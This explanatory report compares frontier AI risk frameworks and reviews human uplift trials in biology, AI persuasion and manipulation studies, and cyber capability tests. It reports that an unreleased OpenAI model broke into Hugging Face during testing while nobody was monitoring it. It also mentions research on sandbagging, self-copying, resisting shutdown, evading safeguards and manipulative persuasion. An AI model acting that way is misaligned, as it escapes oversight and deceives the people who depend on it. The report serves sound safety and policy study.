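Three categories met all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with a "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing danger. It requires them during development if the model has a "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of danger.

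OpenAI rates a model High in the biological and chemical category if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to make a known threat. It rates a model Critical if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without human help. These levels are similar to Anthropic's distinction between known and new weapons. OpenAI expects worse harm from biological weapons than from chemical ones, so it tests mainly for biological capabilities and uses the results to rate the whole category.

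In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers, for instance by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

For self-improvement, High means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI makes an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI tripled the pace, Anthropic could consider its threshold crossed, while OpenAI, judging by speed alone, would not consider the Critical level reached.

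The controls that OpenAI requires at the High level also differ between categories. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only stronger security. A model that is High in biology needs safeguards against misuse as well. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs both, and it also needs safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model with hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past the company's monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Anthropic made a similar argument about AI research. The two companies chose different activities, but each gives the broadest controls to one that could make the other dangers worse.

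The ratings do not measure danger on a common scale. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the Astra model it released in November Critical, the upper threshold, for cybersecurity and High, the lower one, for the other two categories. This does not imply that OpenAI considers hacking more dangerous than weapons biology, because nobody set the thresholds so that equal ratings would mean equal expected harm.

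### How measurability shapes the list

OpenAI's second criterion is separate from how much harm an activity could cause, as the company's treatment of nuclear weapons shows. A nuclear explosion in a city could easily meet its definition of severe harm, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked categories to "research categories", which it studies without yet setting thresholds. The company said that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

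The physical obstacles are a reason to think that AI adds little risk, because a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium, but secrecy only keeps OpenAI from finding out how much risk AI adds. OpenAI's list of three tracked categories does not show how much each reason contributed to leaving out a fourth. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and it plans to consult the US government on how to assess the risk.

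Anthropic's list has changed in a similar way. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its two weapons thresholds of 2026 cover only chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic includes "weapons development" among the fields where automated research could be dangerous.

Most of OpenAI's other research categories concern AI systems that act on their own. One is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, which makes the test misleading. OpenAI also studies whether models could copy themselves and resist shutdown, and whether they could undermine the safeguards placed on them. It said the scenarios for autonomous action and self-copying were not yet developed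 enough for full tracking.

Anthropic's policy gives misalignment its own threshold. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment only if a model can act alone for long periods and has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category. A deceptive model with no dangerous skill in biology, hacking or AI research would not trigger this requirement. That may be reasonable if such a model could do little damage, but it would be a mistake if the model could cause severe harm with skills that nobody had thought to track, such as managing a company's finances or a ministry's records.

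### Persuasion leaves one list and joins others

OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a category until April 2025. The company then removed it, saying that the risks of persuasion do not fit the framework's criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws on labelling where content comes from.

The argument from severity depends heavily on how OpenAI counts harm. An AI-run campaign that used false claims to swing a national election would kill nobody directly, and if it also did little economic damage, it would not count as severe. Saeri and colleagues could have counted it as a catastrophe if the damage went far enough, because their definition includes civilisation-scale harm to democratic norms. Persuasion may also fail OpenAI's criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since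 it may work slowly and voters can sometimes reverse its effects at the next election.

The argument about society concerns which control works, and would apply even if persuasion were extremely dangerous. Although OpenAI does not track persuasion as a severe risk, it still prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates influence operations that use them. The campaign manager who wants messages for undecided voters would therefore be breaking OpenAI's rules.

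Specialists disagreed about the changes to the framework as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised the clearer categories and the greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were concerned. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model whose risk it rated above "medium". The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work.

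Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition came out of its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The two leading developers made their decisions within six months of each other. Evidence on how persuasive AI systems are cannot by itself settle this disagreement, which is partly about whether damage to people's political judgement belongs in the same category as mass death.

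OpenAI has since put manipulation back on a published list of risks. The list is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its description of manipulation includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes.

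Manipulation is the only one of the four for which OpenAI has set no graded levels of capability. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues, much as it did in 2025, that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. The company has therefore changed its list of risks much more than its stated plans for handling them.

OpenAI's legal document also defines harm using figures like those in SB 53, which are far lower than those in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet its upper two levels for hacking and for biological weapons repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If OpenAI had calculated those thresholds from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent, the much lower harm figures should have led to lower thresholds. The repetition suggests that the company based them on recognisable steps in ability, such as running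 a whole attack without human help.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act and SB 53 are laws. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. The code specifies the four systemic risks that appear in OpenAI's legal document, which is why OpenAI came to address manipulation again after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

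The AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, in areas such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Most of these uses could seriously harm a person's rights or safety without coming close to a catastrophe, and the legislators did not intend "high-risk" to mean "potentially catastrophic". For example, the list includes software that sorts job applications, while a general-purpose model that could help to design a pathogen falls under the rules on systemic risk.

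The EU's high-risk list includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote, which could cover software that sends voters persuasive messages. It excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign, such as a program that plans the candidate's travel. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It originally set most duties for high-risk uses to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

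SB 53 is narrower because its definition of catastrophic risk has no category for persuasion or for automated research as such. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks but lets them choose most of the controls. OpenAI uses its legal document for this purpose.

Other official and proposed schemes grade dangers by level. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, of September 2026, contains principles for grading risks. In the United States, a November 2026 proposal called *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would set hazard levels modelled on nuclear and biosafety practice. In biosafety, a laboratory that handles harmless microbes needs little more than clean benches and hand-washing, while one that handles Ebola needs sealed rooms and full protective suits. The biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the planned work. A similar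 scheme for AI could set different controls for activities that a simple list would treat alike, such as explaining how a virus spreads and redesigning it to spread faster. Regulators would still have to decide which level each activity belongs to.

The table compares the lists that deal with catastrophic or systemic risk.

| List | Legal status | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Persuasion or manipulation | AI research | AI acting outside human control |
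|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Voluntary | Two thresholds | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold for high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Voluntary | Tracked | Tracked | Removed in 2025 | Tracked | Mostly under study |
| Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 | Voluntary | Included | Included | Added in 2025 | Included | Included, with an exploratory approach |
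| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Written to meet legal duties | Three levels | Three levels | Included without levels | Part of loss of control | Three levels, mostly exploratory |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Included | Included | Included | Part of loss of control | Included |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Expert-level help | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Not included | Not included | Evading the control of developer or user |

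Biological and chemical weapons are the only danger that every list treats as a full category. This is good evidence that people with different duties and interests take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that biology has the greatest expected harm, since none of the lists includes a published calculation comparing it with the other dangers.

### OpenAI's rewrite after August 2026

A list can include the right activity without putting controls where they are needed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two immediate causes: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and early evidence that Astra, then still in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging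 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing.

OpenAI had always tracked hacking as a category, and its 2025 framework had warned that a capable model might get past the company's safeguards. But OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal use of models and its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Controls that begin at a capability threshold generally have this weakness because they depend on the developer knowing how capable the model is, and the developer may find out only by running it.

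For models above a certain level of ability, OpenAI then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It also strengthened the barriers between its research systems and the internet. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused many Astra workloads until they met the new security requirements and let those that already did continue.

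OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI has said that its revised framework will bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect the environments in which future models operate. In mid-November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the released model under the same three categories as in 2025. OpenAI's announced reasons for revising the framework concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion.

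### How much weight the lists can bear

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study in which outside researchers examined risk tolerance, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. One criterion was whether a company documents and justifies the risks it leaves out, and the study criticised companies that excluded risks without explanation.

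When a company explains why it excluded an activity, the explanation is useful even to people who disagree with it. OpenAI's critics can argue that its definition of severe harm is too narrow, or that political manipulation could become irreversible. Critics have much less to dispute when a company says only that it has concentrated on its highest priorities, as Anthropic does in the introduction to its policy.

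Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their lists short. Listing an activity may force a company to postpone a profitable product or refuse paying customers, and the controls can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and the company also accepted delays to its research. But warning of extraordinary dangers can help sell a product by making it seem powerful. Both incentives are reasons to look for evidence from someone who does not sell the model, though neither shows that a particular entry is wrong.

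Competition affects how a company handles a danger it has listed. OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections. It would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Under this marginal-risk reasoning, controls on an activity could weaken even though the activity is no less dangerous.

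The AI Act excludes military systems, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. These exclusions reflect governments' own interests, political choices and limits on legal authority, rather than a finding that AI is safer in those settings.

The lists are also less independent than they look. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's example. The EU code then shaped what OpenAI put in its legal document. Agreement among five authors is strong evidence when they have investigated separately, but it may count for little more than one careful opinion if they have read one another's drafts and consulted many of the same specialists. The companies do not simply copy each other, though, since they disagree about persuasion.

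The grading study found that companies generally lack a systematic way to look for unidentified risks. OpenAI's list includes only risks with a known causal path and a workable test, so it is especially likely to omit unidentified ones. A company may discover such a risk only after releasing the model.

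## Trials with people: biology and persuasion

Companies' thresholds for biological weapons depend on how much a model helps someone who lacks expertise. The most direct way to measure this is to give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare their results. Researchers have run large trials of this kind in biology and in persuasion. AI made little measurable difference to beginners in a laboratory, but it changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. Neither result shows how likely a catastrophe is, because both kinds of trial stop many steps short of one.

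### How an uplift trial works

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, which is safe but needs some of the same skills. They randomly assign volunteers to use either AI or only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the two groups' success rates. If people chose their own group, keen computer users might pick AI and succeed for reasons unrelated to it. Random assignment tends to even out such differences if the groups are large enough.

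A small trial can easily miss a real effect. If AI doubles the chance of success from 10% to 20%, and a trial has ten people in each group, the group with AI would by chance do no better than the group without it in nearly four trials out of ten. A standard test of statistical significance would detect the doubling less than one time in 20, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from a trial that size offers little reassurance.

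Many of the early biology trials were about this small, as a list in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND had 15 teams play attackers, some with a language model and the web, the rest with only the web. It found no significant uplift (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time). An eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 found no evidence of uplift, while the results of a ten-person pilot by another group tended to favour AI. Yet in a 2025 trial without laboratory work, Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for its model Claude Opus 4.

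Developers still run small trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival model. Both groups had AI, so the trial addressed marginal risk but could not show how much either model adds to a web search. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

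### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. Those judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

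The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

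The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

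Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this combined analysis because so few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The estimated range suggests that the models of mid-2025 could have doubled the chance of success but are unlikely to have tripled it.

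The participants partly limited how much AI helped. Those who used AI more did not do better, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that beginners had trouble recognising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

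### Beginners at a computer

The uplift was much larger for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and programming problems relevant to biological security, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

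The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as "4.16 times more accurate" and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, they are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is about three and a half times the original. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27%. The effect is therefore smaller than a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, but hard to attribute to chance.

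Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. On a test of solving practical problems in virology, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the novices. On most tests the best AI model scored higher alone than the novices did with its help, so here too people didn't get as much from the models as they could have. AI helped on every test except a virology design problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper, so part of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding the right information.

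Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some of these users may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, so the figure doesn't show that all of them got past the safeguards.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI may help much more with analysis than with physical work. The two trials also differ in how they score people. Someone who reasons well but makes one error in a long laboratory procedure fails, while someone answering many separate questions gets credit for each. The review adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. This matters for Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with about that much training.

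### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls its position on the biological risk from its models a "zone of ambiguity". The models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is very different from doing it. Trials with people in real laboratories could help settle the question, but they are slow. Anthropic supported one and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

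The results of Active Site's trial lagged behind new models. Participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Fable 5 four months later.

The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial had shown that the models of 2025 made novices much more successful, the finding would still count today, because few people would expect better models to help novices less. A finding of little uplift applies only to the models in the trial and to people with about as much practice in using them, so a company cannot use it to justify removing the filters from a model released a year later.

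In such cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards without proof that a model had crossed the threshold, starting with models it released in May 2025. It says its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. Faster trials would help. Hong and colleagues recommend measuring how far people get instead of whether they finish, because that gives researchers something to compare even when almost everyone fails.

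### From a laboratory task to a weapon

Even a trial that found large uplift would cover only a small part of what an attack requires. Someone has to want to commit mass murder and choose a biological weapon to attempt it. They need a workable plan, materials and a place to work. They have to carry out every stage and join the stages, produce something dangerous rather than a harmless stand-in, and release it without being caught. The disease then has to spread faster than doctors and governments can contain it.

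Zhang and colleagues measured some of the knowledge needed for the plan. Hong and colleagues measured some of the laboratory work, as separate, simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied. No trial has measured the remaining steps, and most of them could not be tested ethically. Both studies recruited novices, so their results cannot show whether AI could replace the rare specialist in a well-funded team, which is what Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is about.

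AI could also change the number of attempts, which a trial that recruits and pays its participants can't measure. The AI group at Active Site did start more of the tasks than the other group. If AI affects people with bad intentions similarly, some who would have given up at the planning stage might go on to try.

Suppose the 1.4 figure applies to the laboratory stage as a whole and AI changes nothing else. An attack then becomes 1.4 times as likely. For the hypothetical attack that kills 10 million people, this adds 4,000 expected deaths a year if the yearly chance without AI is 1 in 1,000, but only four if it is 1 in a million. The same trial result could therefore support strict controls or hardly any, depending on how likely an attack is without AI.

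### How far AI moves opinions

Persuasion is much easier to test because researchers can safely try to change people's minds about an issue such as rail policy. In the usual design, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system that argues for one side, and then rate it again. The effect is the difference in average agreement between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some people may move only from mild to strong agreement, so an effect of ten points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

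Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Of the instructions given to the models, telling them to use facts and evidence worked best.

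Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training mattered more. Extra training in choosing persuasive replies raised a small open model's effect from about six points to nine, making it roughly as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so controls at the leading AI companies would not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

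A later set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional fundraisers, and they competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

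| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come mainly from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and typing speed, the lead disappeared.

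Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. These are the longest follow-ups of AI persuasion so far, and most participants had one short conversation on each issue.

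In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Surprisingly, the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already agreed. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's opinion, and researchers who measured only opinions would miss the effect.

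### Accuracy and manipulation

The most persuasive AI systems often made less accurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. When they told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI system with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, they estimated, compared with 16% on average.

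False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. The number of claims did matter, and models that make more claims get more of them wrong. A developer might therefore be able to make a model more truthful without making it much less persuasive. Listeners are unlikely to penalize false claims themselves, because in the comparison with human experts, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

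*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested manipulation more directly. In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had been instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

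Among people who initially opposed the policy position that the model or the cards argued for, 46% changed sides after talking to the model when it had only a hidden goal, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. On investments, the figures were 62% and 35%. On health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Results also differed between countries, with the largest differences between India and the other two, so a test in one country or on one subject does not reliably predict results in others.

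Explicitly instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of replies containing manipulative techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more effective on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in participants' views. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to count these techniques, and it was much less reliable on borderline cases than on clear ones, so the percentages are approximate.

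A filter for threats and appeals to guilt would catch some objectionable messages but miss the most effective method, which looks like ordinary argument with plenty of evidence. Checking the evidence would be a more useful control, but it would take much more work.

### From a shift in opinion to a catastrophe

An election is the most familiar route from persuasion to large-scale harm. Suppose a campaign uses AI to help a candidate who would go on to dismantle democratic checks or start a major war. Several things would have to be true:

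| Condition | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Many voters talk to the campaign's AI without being paid to | Not in these experiments; one simulation estimates the cost |
| The effect lasts until they vote | About a seventh remains after five to ten months |
| They act on it | Petitions and small donations, but not votes |
| Rival campaigns do not cancel it out | Not measured; participants faced one persuader at a time |
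| The shift is large enough to change the winner | Depends on how close the election is |
| The winner causes a catastrophe, and nobody stops it in time | Beyond the reach of any trial |

Reaching enough voters is probably the hardest condition to meet. If a campaign persuaded 10% of all voters to have one conversation just before the vote, its candidate would gain about 1.3 points. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, the gain would be about 0.2 points. Both estimates generously assume that each point of agreement turns into a point of support. Either gain could decide a very close election but would not matter in most others.

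*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, persuading a million voters would cost $48 million to $74 million instead of $100 million. The saving would help a campaign, but a rich one could already afford the higher cost. The paper concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, but that better models or easier ways to reach people could change this. Models have improved a great deal since then.

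A campaign against vaccination during a pandemic could cause mass death more directly, because each person who refuses a vaccine adds to the danger. None of these experiments tested a decision with such high stakes for the person making it.

### Should persuasion rank high or low?

People who rank persuasion high can point to dangers outside election campaigns. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that runs one can easily reach them. If the company, a government that controls it, or a misaligned model tilted those conversations slightly in one direction, the small shifts might add up, and few users would spot the false claims. AI suppliers could gain this influence even if every campaign had equal access to AI. An AI system could also target a few people, such as the officials who decide whether to launch a military strike or the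 engineers who decide whether a new model is safe. It would need to convince them only once, so it would not matter that the effect fades. Such persuasion could make almost any other danger worse.

The argument for ranking persuasion low is that AI adds little to the existing risk. Politicians, newspapers and advertisers have always tried to change people's minds, and five to ten months after a conversation, AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. Its advantage came from supplying arguments quickly, and these experiments show no sign that it can override a person's judgement. Voters have limited attention and settled views, and opponents can use the same tools.

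The comparison with human persuaders probably understates what AI adds, since most people who talk to a chatbot would never have met a champion debater. There is a serious possibility that small shifts add up, but nobody has shown that they do. The experiments used strangers in brief text conversations, and nobody has published a comparable trial of months of repeated contact or of officials making important decisions.

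On this evidence, persuasion should rank below biological weapons work among activities that could cause sudden mass death, even though its measured effect is larger and much better established. People can intervene at most of the steps between a changed opinion and a catastrophe, while a contagious disease may become impossible to contain within weeks of its release. The gap is narrower for a regulator who also counts permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, and it could close if a trial showed that the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

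## Tests of AI models: cyber operations and automated research

Trials with volunteers are so slow that newer models are usually in use before the results come out. Tests of hacking and AI research often don't need volunteers, because a model can now attempt a whole task by itself. Testers give it a simulated company network or a faulty research program and record how far it gets. The results show that the leading models can break into fairly well-defended networks without human help, but they are much weaker evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

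### From a score to a threshold

A capability test is a set of tasks whose results a program or an expert can check. Testers run a model on each task, often several times, and report how much it completes. A score of 60% has no obvious meaning for safety, so developers also set an indicative threshold, a score above which a model may need stronger controls. This threshold is often the score of a strong human expert.

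OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model the company released in September, applies this method to biology. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the score reached by the top fifth of experts. For the fourth, which tests hands-on knowledge, it is the score experts would get if they answered each question by majority vote.

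| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting well-known published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra refused some questions, so testers could not tell whether it knew the answers. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the percentages imply that Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and declined 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 86% here. Astra passes the 80% threshold under either organisation's method and fails it only if refusals count as wrong.

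Astra passed three of the thresholds. There is no formula for converting the four results into a rating, but OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It said that laboratory trials with people might change that conclusion.

For the higher Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as predicting how small changes to a human protein affect what it does. Astra scored 0.40 on that task, below the threshold of 0.60, and also missed the thresholds on the other three. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. If the experts had favoured a threshold of 0.35 for the protein task, Astra would have exceeded it without being any more dangerous.

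### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can do. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

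According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did much better than even the faster rate predicted and began to exceed what AISI's tests could measure. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. Since the two companies' models reached similar levels, a rule aimed at one developer would not have contained the ability.

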